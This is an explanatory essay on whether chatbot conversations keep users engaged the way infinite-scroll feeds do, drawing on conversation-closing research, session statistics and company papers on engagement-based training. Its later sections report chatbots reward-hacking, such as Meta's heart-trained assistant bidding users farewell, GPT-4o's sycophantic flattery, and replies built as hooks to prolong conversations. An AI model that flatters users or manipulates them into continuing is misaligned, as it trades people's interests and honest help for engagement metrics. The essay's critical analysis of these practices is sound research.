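This is a reasonable way to judge TikTok, which has all of these features. It is less useful for deciding whether a chatbot resembles TikTok, because a chatbot has only some of them. If only the full combination keeps people using a product, then the lack of a final page in a chatbot conversation is weak evidence of how long people will stay in it.

### How experts read the evidence

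Two expert reports published in November 2026 go further than these experiments do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published its review of addictive online design on 11 November. The summary uses cautious language about harm, saying that problematic use "might result" from such design and that there are "potential risks" to wellbeing. It also says the review covers gaps and points of debate. It is less careful about whether the designs work, because it says the review explains the psychological mechanisms that "underpin their effectiveness", which assumes that they are effective. The Netflix experiment supports that assumption for autoplay, but the support is much weaker for infinite scroll on its own.

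The day after the review came out, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the whole category of "addictive" design. In ITIF's statement (2026) on a consumer protection law proposed by the Commission, Patrick Grady said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He also argued that if "addictive" just means leading to excessive use, books and television might qualify.

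Grady has a point about addiction, since none of the experiments above diagnosed anyone. But the premise doesn't require addiction, because a person can watch one episode more than they meant to without having a disorder. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, also notes that the effects of design have been easier to demonstrate than the addiction people talk about. The comparison with books doesn't fit the Netflix experiment either. A gripping novel keeps people reading because of its content, whereas Schaffner's team changed only how the next programme started.

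In the second report, a commission of experts convened by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry* calls on governments to treat problematic internet use as a global public health issue and to regulate features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The commission accepts that the evidence has gaps but considers it strong enough to justify regulation, according to SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026).

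The commission estimates that more than 10% of the world's population uses the internet in a problematic way. Wilkins (2026), in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, reports this alongside a list of features that companies use to keep people online, under a headline that says the internet is "cooking the human brain". But the figure covers gambling, gaming and compulsive spending as well as scrolling. The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) adds pornography and "cyberchondria", which is compulsive searching for health information. Because the estimate combines all these problems, it cannot show how many people would be better off if their feeds were split into pages.

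José César Perales, a professor of experimental psychology at the University of Granada, made broader objections in comments to SMC España. He pointed out that the report came out of experts' deliberations and contains no new empirical work. He thinks the commission left out prominent researchers who would have been more sceptical, and that it reviewed the literature selectively. He also objects to the idea of "problematic internet use". People do countless different things on the internet, so to him the term makes about as much sense as problematic use of the urban environment.

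Perales's criticisms weaken the report as a guide to what infinite scroll does, but they don't settle whether regulation is justified. A government may reasonably act before the evidence is conclusive if the measure is cheap and easy to reverse, as replacing endless loading with a "show more" button arguably is. The commission could be right to recommend the button even though nobody has yet shown how many minutes it would save.

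### What the first premise can claim

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the first premise, that people stay longer when a service continues by default than when they have to do something to continue. Even this rests mainly on one experiment with 76 Netflix viewers. Endless loading plausibly has a similar effect in feeds, since it and autoplay both remove the need to ask for more. But the effect may well be smaller, because people still have to scroll to see each new post, while autoplay requires no action. Etsy's results suggest that the effect can disappear when people come with a purpose.

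The evidence that endless feeds keep people longer than they want is weaker than the evidence that they keep people longer. It comes from people's reports of regret and of losing awareness and control, mostly in studies that did not compare an endless feed with a finite one. *SwitchTube* shows that people can gain a sense of control without spending less time, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the other.

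The narrower version is also harder to apply to chatbots. In the Netflix experiment, people left earlier when they had to press a button before the next episode. Chatbot users already do more than that before each reply. If chatbots do keep people longer than they want to stay, the cause is more likely to be how conversations end and what each party says to prolong them.

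## How a conversation ends, between people and with a chatbot

The second premise of the argument is that a chatbot conversation lacks an endpoint in the same sense that an endless feed does. Conversations between people have no built-in end either, although some critics say they have natural stopping points that chatbots have lost. People have to end a conversation together, and they usually do so at a time that suits neither of them.

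### How two people end a call

The classic account of how people end conversations is *Opening up Closings*, in which the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks (1973) analysed recordings of everyday talk, much of it on the telephone. They began with two features of conversation: one person speaks at a time, and the speaker keeps changing. Whenever a speaker reaches a point where they could have finished, somebody else may or should take over. This rule applies after every utterance and doesn't specify when to stop, so on its own it produces "an indefinitely extendable string of turns".

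To end a conversation, two people have to reach a point together where one finishes speaking and neither expects the other to go on. Falling silent isn't enough, because when it is one person's turn to speak, the other attributes the silence to that person and looks for a reason, such as anger.

People end a conversation with what Schegloff and Sacks call an adjacency pair, which is two utterances by different speakers, one directly after the other, in which the first calls for a second of a matching type. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Once the first part is recognisable, its speaker should stop and the other person should supply the second. Goodbyes come in pairs because the second one shows the first speaker that the other person has understood and agrees to stop. Someone who says goodbye and hangs up without waiting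 for the reply comes across as angry or brusque.

People can't say goodbye at just any point, because the other person may still have something to bring up, and some news will be old by the next call. So people usually start with a pre-closing, such as "okay" or "well", which adds nothing itself but gives the other person a turn to raise something new. If the other person adds nothing either, they have established that neither has more to say, and they can say goodbye. Otherwise, the conversation may continue for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page 20.

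Suppose Ruth rings Tom to ask what time dinner is on Saturday, and he tells her it's at seven. Ruth says "okay, well", Tom says "okay", they say goodbye, and the call is over. Now suppose Tom responds to her "okay, well" by asking how her job interview went. His question is the first part of a pair, so Ruth is expected to answer. If she says goodbye instead, he may think the interview went badly or that he has annoyed her. If she answers, they have a new topic, Tom can ask something else about it, and she has to start ending the call again.

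Ruth can end the conversation more firmly by saying that she has to go. Schegloff and Sacks point out that this can interrupt a topic and, unlike "okay", doesn't invite the other person to add anything. People also give the other person's interests as the reason for stopping, which, like having to go, comes from outside the conversation. A caller may offer to stop tying up the phone, and the person who answered may say that the call is costing the caller a lot of money. In one recording, the person who answered mentioned a television programme near the start, and the caller later ended the call by letting them get back to it.

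Speakers can resume a conversation even after saying goodbye. In another recording, one speaker came back on the line after the last "bye bye" and explained that they had nothing particular to say and hadn't felt like hanging up.

Some conversations are easier to close because both people expect them to have a single purpose. Once that purpose is met, they can naturally start closing. If the person who called doesn't go along with this, they may not be satisfied. Many conversations with chatbots are similar, since the user arrives with one request and has a reason to leave once it has been met.

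### Endings at the wrong time

These procedures let people part without giving offence, but they don't get the timing right. In 2021 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni, Daniel Gilbert and two colleagues published a study of 932 conversations. In the first part, 806 people answered an online survey about their last in-person conversation. Most had been talking to someone they knew well, and 88% of the conversations were between people who had known each other for at least a year, according to a commentary by Elizabeth Stokoe excerpted by Loughborough University.

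For the second part, the researchers paired strangers in a laboratory and told them to talk for as long as they liked, from 1 to 45 minutes. Participants who finished early had other tasks to do, so they couldn't go home sooner. Of the 183 pairs, 57 were still talking when the researchers came back after 45 minutes. The main analysis left these pairs out, but including them didn't change the results.

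In *Do conversations end when people want them to?* (Experimental History), Mastroianni reports that only 17% of people in the survey and 16% in the laboratory said their conversation had ended when they wanted it to. About half said it had gone on too long, and about a third wanted it to last longer. On average, the length people wanted differed from the actual length by seven minutes, roughly half the conversation.

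In the laboratory part, both people answered the questions, so their wishes can also be compared. According to Harvard's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?*, about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted and 30% when at least one did. Both had wanted to stop sooner in 46% of conversations, and both would have liked to continue in 10%, even though one of them had ended the conversation. So the usual explanation, that one person stays on to please the other, accounts for only some of the cases.

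The researchers explain this as a failure of coordination. Partners' preferred ending times differed by ten minutes on average, so for most pairs no ending time could have satisfied both people. Partners also hid their wishes out of politeness, and their guesses about when the other person wanted to leave were off by nine minutes. Mastroianni compares a conversation to a motorway with exits some distance apart, where drivers have to get off either before or after they want to.

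In the laboratory, people wanted their conversations to last almost a minute longer on average. Mastroianni says that many journalists misreported the study as finding that conversations go on too long. He also doubts that the average means much, because people could wish for almost any amount of extra time but could not wish to cut more time than they had spent talking.

It is also unclear what these wishes mean. *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor* (Schroeder, 2021) points out that boredom can quickly turn into interest, and that people who leave early might have gained more by staying. Mastroianni's team checked the first possibility in a further study, where 91% of the people who had felt ready to leave said the feeling lasted until the end. This does not settle Schroeder's second point, because being ready to leave is different from judging afterwards that the time was badly spent,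 and unwanted use depends on that later judgement.

A chatbot removes both causes of the coordination failure, because the user is the only one with a preferred length and doesn't have to guess anyone else's. If politeness and guesswork make human conversations run too long, it should be easier to leave a chatbot on time than to leave a friend.

But a chatbot also hardly ever ends the conversation, while a human partner who has to go cuts off many people who would have liked to continue. In Mastroianni's results, those who said their conversation was too short were just as happy as those who said it was about right, and both groups were happier than those who had stayed too long. An ending imposed by someone else may therefore do people little harm.

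### What changes when the partner is a chatbot

A chatbot answers nearly every message, even "thanks" or "okay, well", and its reply may give the user something new to respond to. It also has none of the outside reasons people use to end a conversation, such as dinner or the phone bill. A few models can end a chat in rare cases, but otherwise the user decides when to stop.

Chatbot users have little need for closings, because nobody is left waiting when they stop typing. Schegloff and Sacks made an exception for people who are together anyway, such as a family in their living room, colleagues who share an office or passengers in a car. They described these people as being in a "continuing state of incipient talk". Such people can let a conversation lapse and resume it later without greetings or goodbyes, and nobody takes the silence badly. A chat window that stores the conversation works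 in much the same way, since the user can read a reply on Monday and carry on from the same point on Thursday.

A chatbot conversation usually has no closing. It can stop without one, but users lose a prompt to consider stopping. When someone says "okay, well", both people notice that they could stop now, which is what a stopping cue does on the decision account. A family in a living room may not get this prompt from the conversation either, but they will get others from mealtimes and from each other.

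The table compares what a feed, a phone call and a chatbot do by default.

| | Endless feed | Phone call | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the user does nothing | The current post stays on screen with more below it, or the next video starts | The other person notices the silence and may ask about it | The last reply stays on screen and nothing more arrives |
| Effort to continue | A movement of the thumb | Saying something that fits | Thinking of a message and writing it |
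| Who can end it | The user | Either person, normally with the other's agreement | The user, and a few models in rare cases |
| Social cost of leaving | None | High, unless both people close the call | None for the chatbot, but some users feel one |

The first row shows that a feed, like a chatbot, stays still when the user does nothing, unless the feed plays videos automatically. The usual contrast, in which a feed continues by default and a chatbot stops, is therefore slightly too strong. The two differ more in what the user must do to continue. On a feed, people bring up more posts with the same scrolling they use to read the current one, so they never have to ask for more as a separate step.

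A chatbot user has to think of something to say and type it. People with nothing on their minds can scroll for an hour, but they would struggle to write messages for that long. This protection against long sessions weakens when the chatbot's reply suggests the next message. If a chatbot ends a recipe by offering to write a shopping list, the user only has to type "yes", which is not much more work than scrolling.

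The last row depends on how the user sees the chatbot. Few people feel rude when they abandon a conversation with a chatbot about a spreadsheet, but companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend or partner. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the companion app Replika, in which users came to see the chatbot as having emotional needs and felt obliged to it. Users who feel this way may overstay for the same reason that people overstay with each other.

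### How language models write an ending

Language models can write a goodbye, but in at least one large comparison their goodbyes differed from people's. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, write both sides of phone calls between strangers. They compared 200 calls from each of six set-ups with 200 real calls from Switchboard, a collection in which strangers talked about a set topic.

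The clearest difference was in the pre-closing. People said "okay" or "all right" in 83% of the real closings, while the models' closings hardly ever contained either, even though the models were instructed to use "okay" in most of the set-ups. The models' turns were also longer, averaging 29 to 38 words for GPT-4, about 55 for Claude, and 9 and 12 for the smaller models, compared with about 5 in human closings.

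The models' characters were more effusive than people about how much they had enjoyed the call. People who have just met often say "see you soon" only to be polite, but many of the simulated callers made actual appointments. All the models also asked more questions over the whole call than people did. By Schegloff and Sacks' account, the callers would have had to answer each question before anyone could leave.

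Some of the simulated calls never reached a closing. GPT-4 produced one in 136 of its 200 calls when it had no instructions about how to end, and in 196 when it was told to end politely. Claude, with similar instructions, produced one in 167 calls in one set-up and 158 in the other. These counts don't show how readily the models would stop on their own, because the researchers had told them to keep going for 50 turns and not to start ending too early. GPT-4's increase does suggest that the wording of a model's instructions can greatly affect whether it produces a closing.

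The study is also a limited guide to chatbots because two models simulated a phone call, which differs from a chatbot answering a user, and the models are now several generations old. But Mayor and colleagues cite a similar problem in work by Ivey and colleagues, where models imitating what real people wrote to ChatGPT had trouble reproducing their tendency to end the conversation.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a similar pattern in a company's tests of its customer-service chatbot. Real customers sent a median of three messages per conversation, while simulated customers sent six. A quarter of the simulated conversations reached the eight-message limit. In these last two cases, software played the user, so the difficulty with stopping isn't confined to the assistant role.

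People who play the assistant can also have trouble ending a conversation. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports on Chorus, a chat service in which groups of online workers wrote the replies. The workers often couldn't tell whether a user had finished, so they asked whether there was anything else. They judged this differently from one another, so a user might get the question several times. One person, who wanted to know what to eat after dental surgery, finally wrote, "Why keep asking?" On average, workers sent 18 messages per session and users sent 8.

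Money may have played a part, since the workers earned points for each contribution and for staying available while a user was idle. But asking "Anything else?" is also awkward. It works like a pre-closing, because it gives the user a last chance to bring something up. It is also the first part of an adjacency pair, so a user who has already said thank you has to reply again. The workers knew how to end conversations in their own lives, but as assistants they had to leave the decision to the user, and asking whether the user was finished prolonged the conversation.

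### How long conversations last

Most of the conversations with general assistants that researchers have collected are very short, which suggests that the lack of a closing is not enough to keep people talking. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two large collections. WildChat contains 3.2 million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs, and at least half of them consist of a single exchange. The ShareChat collection contains 142,808 conversations that users made public through a link, with a median length of two exchanges. The averages in ShareChat range from 1.41 exchanges for Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, to 5.28 for ChatGPT. People probably share their more interesting conversations, so the ShareChat figures may be higher than those for ordinary use.

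Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, report higher averages for parts of the same collections, 3.3 for WildChat and 6.9 for ShareChat. But they counted only replies that the user answered, which excluded every conversation with just one exchange.

Conversations with companion apps are much longer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI donated. On Character.AI, people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,664 sessions from 237 Character.AI users, and the sessions averaged about 100 messages.

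| Conversations | What the researchers counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ChatGPT) | Exchanges | 1.61 | 1 |
| ShareChat (five assistants) | Exchanges | 4.62 | 2 |
| Customer-service chatbot | User messages | – | 3 |
| Character.AI, donated transcripts | Turns | 64 | 32 |
| Replika, donated transcripts | Turns | 564 | 30 |

A transcript of 32 turns contains about 16 exchanges, which is eight times the median for ShareChat. The true gap is probably smaller, because users chose which companion transcripts to donate and the researchers then removed those too short to be meaningful. A few very long transcripts also account for most of Replika's average.

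A long transcript may not come from one long sitting either, because users can return to a saved chat over many days. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which also covers Character.AI and Replika, instead counts turns across each user's whole history, with an average of 439 and a median of 47. Among users whose records included times, the median was two sessions. So a small number of people talked to their companions a great deal, while at least half either used them briefly or shared only a small part of their conversations.

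Even with these reservations, the contrast is hard to explain if a missing endpoint is what keeps people talking. ChatGPT and Character.AI both wait after each reply and will answer another message, yet people usually leave ChatGPT after an exchange or two and stay with Character.AI for much longer. Their reason for using the chatbot seems to matter more than the missing endpoint. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds a similar difference within ChatGPT, where conversations about learning, advice, personal reflection and new ideas ran longer than those in which someone wanted one piece of output.

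This fits the evidence from search and shopping, where endless results did little to keep people who had come for something specific. It doesn't show that people spend little time with general assistants, since someone can start twenty short conversations in a day, but it does limit the second premise. For most requests, people seem to stop because they have what they wanted or because continuing means writing another message, even though the chatbot could always continue.

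### Designs that ask less of the user

The difference between chatbots and feeds depends on users having to think of a message and write it. Designers can reduce that work, and some of their designs make chatbots more like feeds.

The simplest is a suggested reply, a button that sends a ready-made message when the user taps it. Because the user doesn't have to think of what to say or type it, continuing takes about as much effort as pressing "load more" at the bottom of a feed. If stopping cues work by making it take effort to continue, such buttons should make conversations longer. If they work by prompting a decision, the buttons should matter less, because the user still has to stop and choose. Perplexity has long listed related questions under its answers, yet it had the shortest conversations in ShareChat. This is only weak evidence about the buttons' effect, because nearly two-thirds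 of the requests to Perplexity were for information, and people who want a fact tend to leave once they have it. A proper test would show the buttons to some users of the same chatbot and hide them from others.

Voice modes, in which the user speaks and the chatbot answers aloud, change how a conversation ends as well as how much effort it takes. With text, a user who does nothing has in effect left. If a voice mode keeps listening after each reply, the user has to act to leave, or wait for the software to time out. Silence may also feel different. After years of telephone calls, people may hear a pause after a spoken question as their own failure to answer. Long farewells would be more of a nuisance, because a user can skim 55 written words but has to listen to spoken ones or interrupt. These predictions follow from the theory of closings and still need testing. People may spend less time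 talking to a chatbot than typing to one, for example because they can't talk to it on a crowded train.

Some chatbots also send the first message. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes ten people's conversations with a companion app over a total of 430 days of use. The companion spoke first on 217 of those days, the user on 207, and the app itself on the other six. This changes the first row of the comparison between feeds, calls and chatbots, because a user who does nothing now receives a message. If the message is a question, such as how the interview went, the user is in Ruth's position before deciding to talk.

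A message of this kind works more like a notification than like infinite scroll. The app also had a daily streak that rewarded people for returning, a habit tracker and several small games. With ten users and no comparison group, *RealCompanion* cannot show whether the companion's messages led people to talk more. It does show that a chatbot can send a message without waiting for its user, and that designers choose whether it stops after each reply.

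Feeds of AI-generated video remove the user's part almost entirely. OpenAI launched one, the Sora app, in September 2025. Meta had its own, Vibes. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) compared it to TikTok with bots in place of nearly everyone involved. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice OpenAI added to *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI reportedly closed Sora because it used too much computing power, not to retreat from addictive design. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cull of projects that needed too many servers, and reports that the company plans to bring Sora back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop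 scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) says in its headline that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but its summary attributes the decision to Sora's use of computing power.

Companies that make chatbots also made these products. A model generates what people see in them, but users scroll instead of writing, so the experiments on endless loading, autoplay and recommendations apply to them directly.

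## What happens when a chatbot is trained on engagement signals

The third premise of the argument is that companies select chatbots using signals that reward continued conversation. Even if a chatbot waits after every reply, its makers may have chosen it over other versions because people kept answering it. Several companies have published papers on how they used such signals, with results from live tests on their own users. This evidence is more direct than anything outside researchers have on infinite scroll.

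### How Chai Research rewarded replies

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used records of user behaviour to make the characters more engaging. The models are now long out of date, but the paper sets out every step.

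The chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model that the team used in a version trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. What the company ultimately wanted was retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. But retention after 30 days takes 30 days to measure, so the team also used a quicker measure, mean conversation length. For a set of conversations $D$, where $|C|$ is the number of exchanges in conversation $C$, this is

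$$\text{MCL}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D}|C|$$

Three conversations of 2, 4 and 12 exchanges, for example, have a mean length of 6.

To raise this number, the team had to find out which replies kept people talking. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it. In a conversation of $L$ exchanges, the user sends $L - i$ messages after reply number $i$, so the label $y_i$ is

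$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L - i \geq K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, so this version follows the paper's definition in words.)

The team then trained a reward model, a second and smaller language model that scores the chatbot's replies. Its score for a reply $r_i$ is the estimated probability that the label is 1, given the user's messages $u$ and the chatbot's earlier replies:

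$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Finally, the team used these scores to choose what users saw. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated $N$ different replies, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest score. If $S$ is the set of candidates, the chosen reply is

$$r_i = \underset{r \in S}{\text{argmax}}\; R(r)$$

This method, called best-of-$N$ sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. GPT-J generated the same mixture of replies as before, but users now saw mainly those that the reward model rated most likely to get an answer.

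### A problem solved in six exchanges

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their washing machine won't drain. In its first five replies, the chatbot asks about the model and suggests checks that don't help. In the sixth, it explains how to clean the filter, which works, and the user closes the app.

With $K = 1$, the five replies that failed to fix the machine get a label of 1 (success), and the sixth, which fixed it, gets a 0 (failure). With $K = 2$, which worked better in Chai's tests, the fifth reply also gets a 0.

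The result also depends on whether the user says thanks before leaving. If this user had typed "thanks", the chatbot would have replied, and the conversation would have had seven exchanges. With $K = 1$, the advice about the filter would then have been labeled 1, and the reply "you're welcome" would have been labeled a failure.

A reward model trained on labels that count the end of a conversation against the last reply will tend to score a complete answer below one that leaves something open. When people leave because their problem is solved, the last reply is always the one that solved it. A single mislabeled reply does little harm among millions, and people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a bus arriving, mostly add noise because they leave after good and bad replies alike.

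This mattered less for Chai than it would for a general assistant. Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who find a reply captivating will keep talking. That is reasonable when the product is a story or a flirtation, but it is a poor assumption when someone asks a practical question, such as one about a washing machine.

### What Chai's live tests found

The company gave some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the chatbot without it, and usually compared the two groups over the next twelve hours. According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. But the largest increase in length in the results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a differently trained version of GPT-J. The reward model accounted for about 37%. In another test, with labels from 12 million replies, the increase was 51%. The paper still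 has an "X" in several places where a number should be, so the 70% may come from a test that the team never wrote up.

Even the lower figures are large for a method that only chooses among four replies. Using ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, more than twice as much as making the reward model ten times bigger. The companies with the most users therefore have the most to gain from this kind of training.

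The team included only conversations of up to 100 messages in the averages, because a handful of very long ones could have skewed them. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The results therefore can't show how the reward model affected the heaviest users, who are the people critics worry about most.

The retention figure comes from a separate 30-day test of three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

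| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model. Rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that annoyed people hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as rewarding continuation did. The margins of error on the retention figures are around 4.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

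On Chai, keeping people in a conversation and bringing them back were separate outcomes, though critics tend to treat them as one goal. This complicates the comparison with feeds. Irvine and colleagues note that companies usually want retention most. A company with that priority would have had good commercial reasons not to train on continuation alone.

The team also slowed the chatbot down. Adding one second before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. This fits the idea that friction gets people to stop earlier, although a slow chatbot may also be less fun. The effect was small compared with the effect of changing the chatbot's words.

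### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta tried a different signal and got nearly the opposite behaviour. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can add a heart to a reply by pressing and holding it, but they do so for only about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of training the assistant to earn more hearts.

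The team chose hearts partly as a stand-in for a commercial goal, retention, because the two seemed to correlate. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot will both give it hearts and come back to it.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the training examples. They then used the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, where a chatbot writes replies and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike Chai's method, this changes the chatbot itself.

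The heart score was one of three, alongside helpfulness and safety. The team fixed the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and trained three versions with different weights on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million messages in the live test. The 28% rise was from a low base, taking the rate from 1 heart per 1,000 replies to about 1.28. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate weight and by 16% with the higher one.

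The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and it began to end conversations that had barely started. In one example, a user said hello, and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, the user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant responded with repeated long farewells. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

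People often give a heart as a friendly way to sign off, so hearts cluster on the last reply. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, so the reward model gave farewells high scores and the assistant learned to produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

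Han and colleagues counted heart reactions in the live test, not minutes or messages, so we can't tell whether people left sooner. The study does show that training a chatbot on users' behavior doesn't necessarily make it try to keep them talking.

### Which signals punish an ending

When the person whose washing machine now drains leaves the conversation, the effect on the chatbot's training depends on which record of their behaviour the company uses.

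| Signal | If the satisfied user leaves | What training on it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | Counts against the answer | Replies that leave something to respond to |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | Counts in its favour | Replies that are good enough the first time |
| The user gives a heart or a thumbs-up | Counts in its favour, if the user bothers to react | Warmth, agreement and farewells |
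| The user comes back another day | Counts in its favour, if they return | Usefulness, or attachment |

Only the first signal penalises a chatbot for finishing the user's task. It is also the only one that gives a company a reason to favour hooks, which are closing lines that withhold something or use emotional pressure to get another message.

How highly users rate a chatbot's replies may have little to do with how long they keep talking. When Chai trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give four stars, the highest rating, conversations grew by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. This may be because 84% of ratings were already four stars, which left the reward model little to learn from.

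A signal based on conversation length can also reward behavior nobody meant to encourage. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for a long time anyway may be more likely to turn to romance. The study can't separate these explanations, but either way, a reward model trained on length will learn to give high scores to any kind of message that tends to be followed by many more.

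Engineers know about the problem. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) lists meaningless repeated questions and "forced conversation retention" among the ways a chatbot in training can prolong a conversation without improving it.

### More recent systems

Newer systems combine several signals, and the companies building them have become warier of using any one signal as a direct reward. The most open account is also from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

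The team measured "breadth", based on how many days people used the characters, and "depth", the total amount of engagement among those who used them at all. They don't say whether depth counts minutes, messages or something else. Between July 2024 and April 2025 they released eight versions to the public and compared each with its predecessor for a week. Seven of the eight increased engagement, and the largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The third premise is true for this product, because Meta released new versions after testing whether people used them more.

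Whether users continued the conversation played a smaller part in the training itself. The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used its scores, along with predictions of thumbs-up reactions, to help choose which replies the chatbot should learn from. But they decided that such predictions were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues call this "ending bias", and the same pattern led Meta's assistant to learn to say goodbye.

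The team had also learned that a high predicted score can mislead. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 71% of the time, an unusually large margin. When real users tried version 12, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated such large margins as a warning sign.

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, went further in mixing signals, as described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user would do next, such as gain an insight, complain, abandon the session or return within a few days. It combined 26 of these predictions into one weighted score and trained the chatbot on it. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each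 group, the share of users who came back the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.60.

Before the live test, the team tested other scores on simulated users. Rewarding longer user messages led the simulated users to express more distress and to ruminate. Rewarding only agreement with the chatbot produced 95% of the mixed score's predicted gain in retention, but the simulated users wrote less and revealed less about themselves. Rewarding predicted return directly produced only about half of the gain, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes back days later.

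These results come from simulated users and a second model's predictions of who would return, so the exact effect sizes mean little. The finding about agreement is still worrying, because if flattery brings people back almost as well as a carefully balanced mixture does, a company that looks only at retention may not notice which of the two its chatbot relies on.

Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a target on the grounds that people have to come back to a mental health service before it can help them. They concede that the same method would work for a company that cared only about engagement.

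### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

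OpenAI partly blamed a reward the update had added, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said in an early assessment that it believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had seemed to help when OpenAI looked at it separately before launch.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI normally tries a new model on a small number of users and compares their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and their "usage patterns". The results for this update looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

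The episode is weaker evidence for the third premise than critics sometimes suggest. A thumbs-up doesn't reward the chatbot for prolonging a conversation, and OpenAI didn't report whether people talked to the flattering version for longer. But the episode does show that a company can select a chatbot both through the rewards in training and when it decides what to release. Usage played some part in OpenAI's release decision, though the company hasn't said which patterns it looked at or how much they mattered.

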